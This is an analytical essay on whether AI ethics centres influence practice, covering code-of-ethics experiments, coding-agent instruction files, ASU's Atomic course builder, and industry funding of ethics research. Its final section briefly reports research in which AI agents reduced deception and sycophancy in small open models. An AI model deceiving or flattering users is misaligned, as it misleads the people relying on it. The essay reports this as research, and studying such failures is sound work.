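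Justin Smith-Ruiu, in The Hinternet's *"AI Ethics" Is a Dead End*, attacks the branch of the field that asks which way a driverless car should swerve. He calls it a "laundering scheme" in which a few people with doctorates approve what companies were going to do anyway for profit. This is an accusation of ethics washing, and it doesn't fit well with the claim that ethics work is useless, because companies would gain nothing from academic approval that influenced nobody. Mittelstadt similarly argues that company commitments to ethical principles give policymakers a reason not to regulate. If he is right, the second step of the argument is false as stated, because the principles do change what officials do, for the worse.

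### What the centres publish

The first step in the criticism is that the centres mainly produce principles and commentary. This describes some of them well. *ASU workgroup addresses ethical questions about the use of AI* (ASU News, 2024) reports that the AI and ethics workgroup at Arizona State University's Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics was writing guidelines and frameworks for the use of AI and had just published its first white paper. Oxford's institute also fits, apart from its open-source software. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which is outside the university system, offers columns, a dictionary of terms, a recurring report on the state of the field and summaries of other people's research, such as *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (Gogoll, 2022).

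Other centres do more than comment. Stanford HAI has produced a transparency index, CHAI publishes technical papers, and AISI tests models. Academics have also audited commercial facial-analysis systems. Critics can still say that such work has no effect.

Titles are a poor guide to whether ethics work is practical, because a "framework" can be a list of values or a testing procedure. ASU's *Evaluation framework sets a new benchmark for ethical AI* describes a testing procedure from a team in the university's technology department for finding race, gender and class biases in custom chatbots.

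These few organisations suggest that the first step is roughly true of ethics centres led by philosophers and false of most safety institutes, though they can't show what the typical centre does. Many of Munn's 80 lists also came from governments, companies and professional bodies. The failure of a company's principles is weak evidence about a university centre unless the centre's work resembles those principles.

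### Experiments on codes of ethics

The most direct evidence for the second step comes from an experiment on the ACM's code of ethics, which the society revised in 2018. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States and asked them to imagine starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. A random half learned that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The other half learned that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

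Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Most came from questions that programmers had posted online, on subjects such as collecting user data or being honest with a customer. One resembled the Dieselgate scandal, in which Volkswagen's software cut a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Another resembled a dispute in which an engineer took self-driving car code home from Waymo.

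The ACM code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers to any of the 11 questions. McNamara and colleagues tracked whether the students opened the code or spent at least 30 seconds on the background page, and excluding the two students who did neither did not change the result. Emerson Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018) that it was still admirable for the ACM to maintain a code, and asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

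This is decent evidence that reading a code has no large effect, but the experiment's design limits it. The comparison group had also heard about "strong ethical standards", so the experiment tested only whether the code added anything to a general appeal to ethics. Some dilemmas left little room for improvement. For example, 32 of the 34 students without the code already chose to work late at the office rather than take data home. The groups were also small. In the dilemma about user data, 59% of the professionals with the code picked the second option, compared with 46% of those without it. With about 50 people in each group, a gap has to reach about 20 points to be distinguishable from chance, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also recorded what people said they would do, which may be better than what they actually do.

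In a newer trial, *Codes of ethics in IT* (2025), Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues randomly chose some of 225 IT students and professionals to see a multimedia version of the same code, and also found no measurable difference between the answers of those who saw it and those who didn't. They describe the exposure as passive and suggest testing more active kinds.

Research on other professions is more mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies of simulated decisions in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices, and two that found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) which found that codes had no discernible effect unless organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. This finding supports Munn's point about toothlessness and suggests what would make a code work.

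The prospect of law may get more attention than a code of ethics. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), a randomised survey of more than a thousand US managers, found that information about proposed AI regulation increased managers' perception of the ethical issues. The survey measured the concerns managers reported, whereas the ACM experiments measured the actions developers chose, so the results aren't directly comparable.

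In the McNamara experiment, nineteen students mentioned the Dieselgate scandal afterwards. None of them had been willing to write the test-evading software, while some of the other students had. A memorable disaster may therefore teach more than a code of ethics, but students who follow the news may also be more careful people to begin with. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so nobody could check whether the pattern held among professionals.

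### Ethical rules in the instructions for coding agents

Developers now write instructions for AI coding agents, typically in plain text files that the agent reads before it starts. These files offer a new way to see whether ethical ideas reach daily work. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) collected 40,079 of them from 8,893 public software projects and used two language models to look for statements that matched any of the eight AI ethics principles that the Australian government published in 2019. It found at least one match in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects.

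The statements were concrete. Accountability usually appeared as a rule that a human must approve the agent's work, and transparency as an instruction to explain the work and report it honestly. Fairness became support for disabled users and for other languages. Mittelstadt said the field lacked proven methods for translating principles into rules. Developers seem to be doing some of that translation themselves.

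This doesn't show that the instructions came from ethicists' work. Gao and colleagues matched them by content, not motive, and accept that some may reflect ordinary good engineering. A programmer who tells an agent to ask before merging its changes may never have read a national ethics framework. The instructions also mostly concern the developers and maintainers who work with the agent. They mention the software's users less often, and society or the environment rarely, although public frameworks set out to protect all three. Whether the agents obey the instructions is untested.

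The files are evidence against the strong claim that nothing in the principles has any counterpart in practice, but they don't support the claim that centres introduced those practices.

### Arizona State's principles and Atomic

Arizona State University (ASU) is a useful test because it both wrote the principles and launched the product. According to ASU, faculty members began meeting with technologists from its AI Acceleration team in December 2023 to draft guidance. The university published six design principles in August 2025. ASU's *Faculty Ethics Committee* calls them a "compass for daily decision-making" and describes them as guidelines that can change rather than fixed rules.

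Under the principles, people who build or adopt AI at the university should respect human autonomy and bring the technology's benefits to the community while staying aware of its risks. The principles also include rigorous evaluation of possible harm before release, equitable access, privacy protection, and responsibility shared between individuals and the institution.

Less than a year later, the university released ASU Atomic. For $5 a month, users told a chatbot what they wanted to learn, and within minutes it assembled a course from the university's online teaching materials, including short clips of lectures. 404 Media reported that the university had not consulted the faculty whose lectures it was using, and that the resulting courses were bad. EdScoop's *Faculty at ASU are concerned about a new AI-powered course builder* also described complaints about the lack of notice. The university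 said it was testing an early version to learn what worked. The Washington Times (2026) reported that by 7 May 2026 the pilot had filled up and stopped taking new users.

In Future of Being Human's *Are design principles for responsible and beneficial AI useful?*, Andrew Maynard, who had sat on the drafting committee, compared the product with the principles. He found that the courses didn't identify a clip's instructor or original course, and didn't distinguish copied material from AI-generated material. Users had no way to send feedback, though the university had called the product a public test. The university's terms allowed it to reuse the lectures, but he saw a gap between what was legal and good practice. He couldn't tell whether anyone had rigorously evaluated the possible harms before release. The university might have done a thorough internal review, though the press coverage made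 him doubt it, or a busy organisation might have overlooked some steps. He concluded that the principles could have helped to prevent the trouble, but only if people used them.

The case supports Munn on two of his charges. The principles were toothless, because the university could apparently release a product without showing anybody that it had followed them. They were also so vague that a member of the committee that wrote them could say only that compliance was unclear. For example, it was unclear whether "shared responsibility" meant asking lecturers before cutting up their lectures. A rule such as "get the instructor's consent before reusing a recording" would have settled the question. The university's test for bias in chatbots would have missed the problem, since the complaints were about consent and context.

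The charge of isolation applies less well here, because technologists worked with the faculty from the start. Contact with engineers evidently isn't enough if nobody has the job of checking a product before launch. The principles were of some use after the launch, when Maynard could hold the university to them as a public standard. One university's experience with a faculty committee can't show how often principles fail elsewhere.

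### Law, teaching and clearer questions

Defenders of guidelines accept that guidelines alone are not enforceable. They reply that enforcement is a job for law, and that principles help to prepare the law because a society has to decide what it wants from AI before it can write rules. A published set of principles gives legislators and standards bodies a starting point. Some enforcement can also begin with a company's own promises. In Europe, manufacturers of many products certify their own compliance with safety standards when they apply the CE mark, and they face legal consequences if the declaration is false. A law could treat declarations about AI in the same way.

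This reply, that ethics work changes what officials do, answers the argument directly. Mittelstadt allows for the possibility too, writing that the approach based on principles would count as a success if AI ethics led to a unified legal framework with clear duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes. The European Union has since passed its AI Act, which sets binding obligations according to risk. The Act partly meets Mittelstadt's condition, but the fact that it came after the principles doesn't prove that they shaped it, and legislators might have written much the same law without them. The principles can also delay a law if ministers take voluntary commitments as a reason to wait. Defenders therefore need evidence of how ethics work affected particular laws.

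A centre might also change practice through teaching, because the engineers and officials it trains may work differently years later, even if nobody follows its publications. Gogoll recommends that software teams deliberate about ethics together instead of relying on codes, and somebody would have to teach them how. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), participants discussed ethical problems in technology design in small groups, alongside AI agents, and became more aware of the issues and better at considering a wider range of them. But people who notice an ethical problem may still build the product, and students rarely have the power to make such decisions until much later. Teaching would answer the critics if it changed conduct, but so far the evidence is mainly about what people notice.

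The last reply is that AI ethics is a field of inquiry, and that critics such as Munn confuse it with the guidelines other people derive from it. On this view, a philosopher who works out what is wrong with an argument about privacy has done her job even if no developer ever hears of it. This seems right as a defence of philosophy, but it answers the criticism only by changing the meaning of "practical value" from influencing people's decisions to improving our understanding of those decisions.

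Clarifying a problem can also be practical help. In the lending example, a regulator who didn't know that the two kinds of fairness conflict might demand both, and the bank would be unable to comply. Explaining the conflict would help if the explanation reached the regulator before the rule was final. If it stayed in a journal, a university could still reasonably be proud of it, but a ministry that had paid for advice would have reason to complain.

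## Whether funding compromises the advice

A ministry that pays for clear, practical advice will still want to know who else is paying the adviser. Critics say technology companies have bought much of AI ethics and use it to avoid regulation. That accusation combines several concerns about funding, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Ethics washing

A company that practises ethics washing relies on somebody else's reputation. When legislators start to consider a new rule, the company pays for an ethics programme, preferably at a respected university, and presents it as a reason to wait. Harcourt compares this to "getting a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor".

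A university centre can be completely honest and still be useful for ethics washing, and the more people respect it, the more useful it is. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), for example, describes a 1990 product liability trial in Mississippi in which jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that the tobacco industry's research council had supported. Much of the research was good, though most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. The list made the industry look responsible whatever the studies had found.

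Reading a centre's papers for bias therefore won't show whether a company is using the centre for ethics washing. Better evidence is whether the company cites the centre when arguing against a law, and whether it has changed anything because of the centre's findings.

### Who pays, what they study and what they conclude

Critics often fail to distinguish three claims: that interested parties fund the centres, that the money changes which questions researchers ask, and that it changes their answers. Funding records are enough to establish who pays. Showing that the money changes the questions requires a comparison, ideally of what the same people studied before and after a grant. It is hardest to show that the money changes the answers, because an investigator needs either internal documents or a set of studies of the same question with different funders.

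Money can also change the advice a government hears without changing anybody's mind. Suppose ten professors study facial recognition. Five want to ban it, and five want to require tests for racial bias. A company that sells the software gives grants to the five who favour testing. All ten keep their opinions, but after some years the funded five have hired more students, published more papers and organised more conferences. An official who surveys the field will wrongly think that most experts favour testing, even though every adviser has been honest.

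### Counting the money

The Abdallas produced the best-known count of company funding in AI ethics. They searched the websites and CVs of the 267 research professors in the computer science departments of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to 14 large technology companies. They counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

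There were 49 such professors, and the Abdallas could establish the funding of 33. Of these, 19 (58%) had at some point received a grant or award directly from one of the companies. When they added student funding and past jobs, including internships and consulting, the number rose to 32 (97%).

Both percentages leave out the 16 professors whose websites gave too little information. The 58% would fall to 39% if none of them had received a company grant, and rise to 71% if all of them had. The count also treats a long-finished internship the same as a current laboratory grant. It covers only computer scientists at four rich universities, so it excludes the philosophers and lawyers who staff a centre like Oxford's.

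In the Abdallas' tables, professors who worked on AI of any kind were just as likely to have had direct company funding (48 of the 83 with known funding, also 58%). Technology companies evidently fund many AI academics, but nothing in these figures suggests that the companies singled out those who write about ethics.

The Abdallas also looked at commentary on AI's social effects in *Nature* and *Science*. Of the 17 relevant articles they found, ten (59%) had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to the companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) appears to give the same figure as the share of such papers in "top AI journals", which makes it sound like many more than ten articles.

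For their own, far larger count, Gnewuch and Ruas checked which funders were named in the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies helped fund 10% of the papers published between 2018 and 2022, and public or non-profit bodies helped fund 51%. The rest named no funder. The companies' share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas treat these as minimum figures because they depend on what authors chose to acknowledge. The data stop at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

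A third count, *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), covers natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. It reports a conflict of interest in one in three papers but takes no position on whether such conflicts are a problem.

| Count | Who or what | Tie | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and Abdalla | Computer science professors with an AI ethics paper | Direct company grant or award, ever | 58% of those with known funding; 39% of all |
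| Abdalla and Abdalla | The same professors | Any financial tie, including past jobs | 97% of those with known funding; 65% of all |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Papers at ten AI conferences, 2018–2022 | Company in the acknowledgements | 10% |
| *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* | Peer-reviewed language-processing papers | Conflict of interest | About 33% |

The percentages differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. A professor who once interned at Google counts towards the 97%, but her latest paper would not count towards the 10% unless a company had helped fund it. The counts all support the claim that company money is common in AI research, including among people who write about its ethics. None of them covers centres, so an official who wants to know how a particular centre is funded has to look at its accounts.

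### The MIT Media Lab and the Partnership on AI

Rodrigo Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. Ochigame left the group in August 2019, when Ito acknowledged taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Ochigame described the lab's dealings with technology companies in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019).

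Ochigame argues that companies can accept voluntary principles, or moderate laws that require technical adjustments, but not laws that restrict or ban a product. On this account, "ethical AI" was a lobbying strategy that kept the debate on technical adjustments. In 2019, for example, San Francisco and three other cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that included tests for bias.

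The most detailed episode concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. In November 2018 its staff asked academic members, including the Media Lab, to contribute to a statement on a California bill that would replace cash bail and expand the use of software that scores defendants' risk before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues opposed such software altogether because of their research. They objected that the draft treated the software's faults as technical problems that better data could fix, and they urged Ito to leave the Partnership. Ito complained privately to a financier that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but the lab stayed.

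Neither Ito nor Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who had co-chaired the Partnership, responded to The Intercept's requests for comment, and Microsoft declined to comment. According to Ochigame, the two men had discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", but said their original intentions were nobler. The Partnership described itself as "not a lobbying organization", and its director had told Congress in 2018 that it was a resource for policymakers.

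Ochigame witnessed the events and quotes internal emails, so this account is better evidence than most. But Ochigame also lost the argument and, as the article discloses, had volunteered for a prison-abolition group that was fighting the same software. The Partnership did revise its statement, adding that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. None of its major companies sold pretrial scoring tools, so they had little money at stake in the bill, which Ochigame thinks made the concession easier. This also makes the episode a weaker example of companies protecting their profits, though they may have cared about the precedent.

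The lab's funding doesn't fully explain its decision to stay either. Ito financed many ethics projects through a $27 million fund that MIT ran with Harvard. Most of the money came from two technology investors, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board. The Knight Foundation, a charity, also contributed. Ochigame told Ito at the time that this backing left him free to take a bold position. But Ito was also asking finance and technology executives for new money for MIT and for his own venture funds. The donations he hoped for may have influenced him more than those he already had.

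Ochigame's broadest conclusion is that most well-funded work on ethical AI fits the technology lobby's agenda. Ochigame concedes that some of the research is useful, and gives no count to support "most".

### Which questions researchers ask

Ochigame also gives a good example of a company encouraging research on a particular question. In 2012 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues at Microsoft published a paper that arguably started the mathematical study of fairness in algorithms. Dwork told Ochigame that discriminatory advertising had long concerned her. Microsoft's managers encouraged the work because the company was developing a new advertising system and wanted to offer a service "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame believes Dwork's intentions were honest.

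The research was valuable, and the conflict between two kinds of fairness in the bank example above belongs to the same line of work. But an advertising company has a stronger reason to fund research on how to target people fairly than research on whether to target them at all.

In *The tech industry hijacking of the AI ethics research agenda and why we should reclaim it* (2022), the Danish philosopher Anne Gerdes extends this worry to researchers who take no company money. She argues that ethicists who try to help engineers design better systems have accepted the industry's assumption that the systems will be built regardless. Munn and other critics fault ethicists for being too far from engineering practice, while Gerdes thinks they have let it determine which questions they study. A centre could avoid both criticisms by studying both how to build a system well and whether to build it at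 all, but a company is likely to fund only the first.

The Abdallas found that companies were also well placed to influence what academics discussed. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, had an organiser with a current or recent tie to a large technology company. The exception was a workshop on finance that featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

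This evidence fits the claim that funding changes the agenda, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Computer scientists like problems they can state mathematically, whoever is paying. Public funding also influences which topics academics study. In *Economies of Virtue* (2022), Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues complain that Australian government grants favour research with commercial value, and that only about 17% of applicants win the main award for early-career researchers, which pushes academics towards company money. They admit that they found AI ethics an "eminently fundable" topic, and that their book began with a grant of A$9,000. A study that followed researchers before and after their first company grant would help to separate these influences, but neither the Abdallas nor Gnewuch and Ruas did one.

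### The comparison with tobacco

The claim that funding changes conclusions has its best support outside AI. In 1954, after research linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies published a full-page statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with public health experts. They set up a research council that spent more than $130 million. Lawyers often controlled the grants and, according to research that the Abdallas cite, refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous. They preferred studies that might blame lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. Researchers later found that tobacco-sponsored symposia were more skewed and of poorer quality than other symposia.

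The Abdallas see technology companies following a similar path. Facebook, Google and others began paying for ethics programmes as public opinion turned against them in the late 2010s. Leaked documents showed that Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers. A former member of Google's policy staff described deliberately using a professor to influence policy, although the company has said its academic partnerships are not driven by policy influence.

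The analogy with tobacco companies is weak in several places, some of which the Abdallas point out. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and nobody can trace a death to a recommendation algorithm as easily as to cigarettes. The tobacco companies' intentions came out only through documents released in litigation. No comparable documents exist for technology companies, so the Abdallas don't claim that these companies mean to distort research. Academics who study AI also often have a legitimate reason to work with a company, because they need access to its systems.

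The comparison with tobacco-funded research is also weak because tobacco companies paid to create doubt about a factual question whose answer they had privately accepted. Much AI governance advice concerns choices about values, such as whether safer streets are worth more surveillance. On such questions, a funded researcher who gives the answer her sponsor likes may not be wrong.

The Abdallas say they chose tobacco as a comparison partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because academics who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway research. That reaction may help get them a hearing, but it isn't evidence about AI. The comparison is more useful as a guide to what investigators should look for. For example, Imperial Tobacco stopped funding an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain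 for selling tobacco to a minor. If an AI company withdrew funding from a centre in similar circumstances, that would be strong evidence of pressure.

### Facebook's gift to Munich

In January 2019 Facebook promised $7.5 million over five years for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Facebook (2019) said industry could not answer AI's hard questions alone and praised the "independent academic contributions" it expected from the institute. TUM called the money a "financial gift" in its announcement.

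The institute's director, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, defended the arrangement to Times Higher Education. He had assurances in writing that the institute could spend the money on any research it liked, and no Facebook employee would sit on its advisory board. The money would pay for temporary researchers instead of permanent professors, so he would be under less pressure to seek a renewal. He also saw nothing wrong with Facebook improving its reputation if the research made algorithms fairer or safer, but he said the company could not simply hand over the money and ignore the findings. Raja Chatila, a robotics researcher in Paris, welcomed industry support for such work but warned against treating it as "absolution".

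Members of the left-wing party Die Linke questioned the federal government about the gift, as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München* (2019) records. In July 2019 a Green member of the Bavarian parliament asked whether the state government knew what was in the contract. The state government replied that the ministry did not have the text, according to the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019). It also ruled out any influence by Facebook, based on what the university had told the ministry.

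Parts of the confidential contract reached the German press. Facebook could stop the funding at any time after the first payment, and the university needed the company's written approval to appoint a director other than Lütge. Neither term let Facebook choose the research or edit a paper, and there is no sign that it used either power. But Facebook could punish unwelcome conclusions by ending the institute's main source of money. Lütge may have been honest, and his work deserves to be judged on its merits, but the university should not have called the institute completely independent.

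### Schwarzman's gift to Oxford

Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI exists because of a £150 million gift to the university from Stephen Schwarzman, who runs the investment firm Blackstone. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the institute, told Times Higher Education that the gift protected Oxford's research from financial ties to AI companies (*Academic minds ‘vital’ as fears grow over ‘out of control’ AI*, 2023). She valued this because technology companies were funding more and more AI research, particularly on ethics, and she thought independent researchers could criticise the powerful in ways people with commercial interests couldn't.

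Véliz is right that a donor outside the industry removes one obvious conflict. The institute can criticise Google without risking its main gift, whereas Lütge could not criticise Facebook as safely. But a financier has interests too. Blackstone bought the data-centre operator QTS in 2021 and has invested heavily in the data centres where AI companies run their models. The Oxford gift is more likely to affect what a philosopher writes about private equity, or about the electricity that data centres use, than what she writes about chatbots. Véliz also works at the institute, so she benefits from the funding she defends, as Lütge did.

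The term "individual donor" is too broad to be reassuring. Hoffman gave to the MIT–Harvard fund as an individual, but he was also on Microsoft's board. An official should check where a donor's money is invested as well as where it came from.

### Open Philanthropy and catastrophic risk

The safety institutes depend on a different kind of funder. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funds both CHAI and GovAI. It has no AI product to protect. Its staff believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they support people who work on preventing one.

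In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that this network drew attention to speculative disasters and away from present harms such as bias. They also said the licensing rules it favoured would help the leading AI companies, some of which had links to the funder. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Horizon replied that it did not select fellows for their views on long-term risk.

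A fellowship is more sensitive than a research grant because the fellow works inside the office that makes the decision. Even so, the criticism is mostly that funders select people who already agree with them. A researcher who already believes in catastrophic risk hasn't changed her conclusion by taking a grant from a funder who shares that belief, and officials can reject her argument. The problem is that if one rich funder pays for a large share of the people who advise on a subject, its view can look like a consensus.

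An investor in Anthropic might gain from rules that only large companies can afford to follow, but would lose from a long pause in training new models, which many people worried about catastrophe want. Comparing the recommendations of safety institutes that do and don't receive money from such investors could help show whether the funding changes the advice, though there may be too few institutes without this funding to compare.

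### Which safeguards work

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) want FAccT, a leading academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, to follow medical research and collect fuller information about researchers' interests. Routine disclosure would have given the Abdallas the funding information they lacked for 16 professors. It would also help when a company cites research it has paid for. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt, for example, cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it.

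But an official who learns from a declaration that an adviser has taken Facebook's money still doesn't know how far to discount the advice. In Munich, everyone knew who the funder was from the first day, but they didn't have the contract. A useful disclosure would therefore include the terms: who can end the funding, who approves the director, and whether the funder sees papers before publication.

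An endowment, which a donor gives permanently for a centre to invest, protects the centre from the threat that the donor will withdraw funding. The Munich institute would have been much safer with one. But a donor can still choose the subject or the first director, and the university may hope for a second gift.

When a centre has several funders, no single one can close it. Mixed funding offers more protection when the funders want different things. Five technology companies in a partnership may compete with one another but share an interest in avoiding a ban. Each funder's share also matters. About a third of the money for Toronto's Vector Institute, an AI research body, comes from industry, and the Abdallas think it unreasonable to suppose that the risk of losing that money has no effect on what the institute says in public.

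Publication rights protect research findings most directly, by denying the funder a veto over papers. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that independent academics would study social media's effect on elections and that Facebook would have no prior control over what they published. Such a promise is valuable, but a company can still prevent a study by withholding the data. Lütge's written right to choose his own topics went further in this respect.

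The Abdallas would prefer to separate AI ethics from company money altogether. They suggest moving the field out of computer science departments, or sending industry donations to national funding bodies instead of individual researchers. This would remove a researcher's reason to please a company. But somebody would still have to replace the lost money, and governments can also put pressure on the institutes they fund.

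### Publishing against a funder

Publishing findings against a funder is better evidence of a centre's independence than any contract. New York University's AI Now Institute took part of its early funding from Microsoft and Google, according to Ochigame. In its 2019 report, the institute called for a ban on using emotion-reading software in important decisions about people and a halt to facial recognition in sensitive settings, though Microsoft was selling both technologies.

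Another example from the Media Lab itself is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini of the lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research. It tested three commercial face-analysis products, including Microsoft's, and found that they misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. This is a less demanding test of independence than AI Now's, because a company can fix an error rate and keep selling the product, which is the kind of remedy Ochigame says companies prefer. Gebru later moved to Google and lost her job there in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google called her departure a resignation.

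*The Grey Hoodie Project* is another small example. Mohamed Abdalla had interned at Google and received some of his funding from the Vector Institute, which the paper criticises for staying largely quiet about the ethical issues its funders cause. These cases show that company money doesn't always silence researchers, but not how often it does, because there is no record of the papers people abandoned to avoid offending a sponsor.

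Hostility to AI companies doesn't prove independence, though. In March 2026, Harcourt warned against the idea that "it is always the business of ethics to oppose AI". Officials learn little from a centre that always objects or always approves. The industry might welcome Harcourt's argument that AI's faults are our own, but he gives his reasons in full, and anyone can test them without knowing who paid for his institute. The funder matters more when a centre reports a product's failure rate from data that only the centre and the company have seen.

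## Whether outside researchers know enough about advanced AI

Critics say most centres know too little to advise on frontier AI, however honest they are. They argue that good advice on the most capable systems requires knowing what those systems can do and how their developers control them. Much of that knowledge comes from using models before release, running experiments on very large numbers of chips, and reading a company's internal records. Most centres can do none of this, so their advice may be out of date or irrelevant.

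The critics are largely right about what the centres lack. Universities worldwide produced three significant AI models in 2022, while companies produced 32, according to Stanford figures that Times Higher Education reported in 2023. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England, told the magazine that training a large language system once could cost several million dollars, and asked how many universities could afford it.

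Careful outsiders can reach the wrong answer if they lack access to unreleased models, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit safety institute in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Anthropic gave it data on models that the public could not use, three of which had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With those models included, scores on Anthropic's main index of capabilities had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

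The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress had not changed. A university researcher who told a minister in October that AI was improving steadily would have been wrong, even though that was a sensible reading of the public evidence.

Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's result, because people at OpenAI and Anthropic had already been saying much the same in public. But outsiders couldn't check those claims, and an AI company can have commercial reasons to make its progress sound fast.

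### Papers and citations

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared publications from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They searched a research database for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with terms such as "language model" or "GPT" in the title or abstract, and added publications from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites.

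That gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI. To find the ones about safety and reliability, they searched for words such as "bias", "risk" and "alignment", then had an OpenAI model check the matches, which left 1,178. They divided the credit for joint work, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company was credited with half a paper and half of that paper's citations. The table uses these divided counts.

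| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Citations | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |
| Papers on safety and reliability | 438 | 255 |
| Papers on high-risk uses and harms | 217 | 67 |

The universities wrote more than twice as many papers, but the companies' papers received about 50% more citations. Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. Even after allowing for topic, Strauss and colleagues found that a company paper's odds of being among the most-cited 1% were about 4.5 times those of a university paper.

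These figures are good evidence that company researchers set much of the field's agenda, but they are a poor guide to who gives better advice. Researchers cite a paper when they use its method, compare their results with it or disagree with it, and many study systems that the companies built. A few papers also account for much of the total. The count seems to have missed about 13,000 citations of one OpenAI paper, which would have raised the company's total by almost three-quarters.

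Advice to governments often gets no citations. For example, a lawyer might warn a ministry that the definition of "developer" in its draft law would exempt half the companies the ministry wants to cover. That warning could be very useful, but a citation count would miss it. The figures also cover whole universities, so they don't measure how much the staff of any particular centre know.

The last row of the table is more relevant to governance. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on high-stakes uses such as medicine and finance, and on harms such as misinformation, manipulation, factual errors and copyright violations. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched. Just 22 papers dealt with behavioural topics such as persuasion and flattery, and none of those covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Companies concentrated on testing models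 before release and on alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend).

These percentages are rough because a keyword search misses papers that use other words, and the data stop in March 2025. Even so, they reflect poorly on both groups. The companies hold the records of how people use their products, but anything they publish about harm could help someone sue them. The universities don't have that reason to keep quiet, but they did only slightly better.

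Strauss and colleagues blame the universities' lack of data and an interest in existential risk, which they say spread from companies to centres such as CHAI and Stanford HAI. Counting papers can't distinguish between those explanations, and a professor may also avoid studying hospitals because getting permission takes years.

### AI agents as safety researchers

Safety institutes that do technical work now also have to compete with AI. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic and tried to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

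The result applies to finding a fix for a fault that somebody has already defined and can measure. Human researchers who specialise in such fixes may soon add little unless they direct agents themselves. A company that can pay for thousands of attempts will have an advantage over a centre that can't. However, the experiments used small open models, which universities can also study, so a centre doing this kind of work needs money for computing more than it needs a company's secrets.

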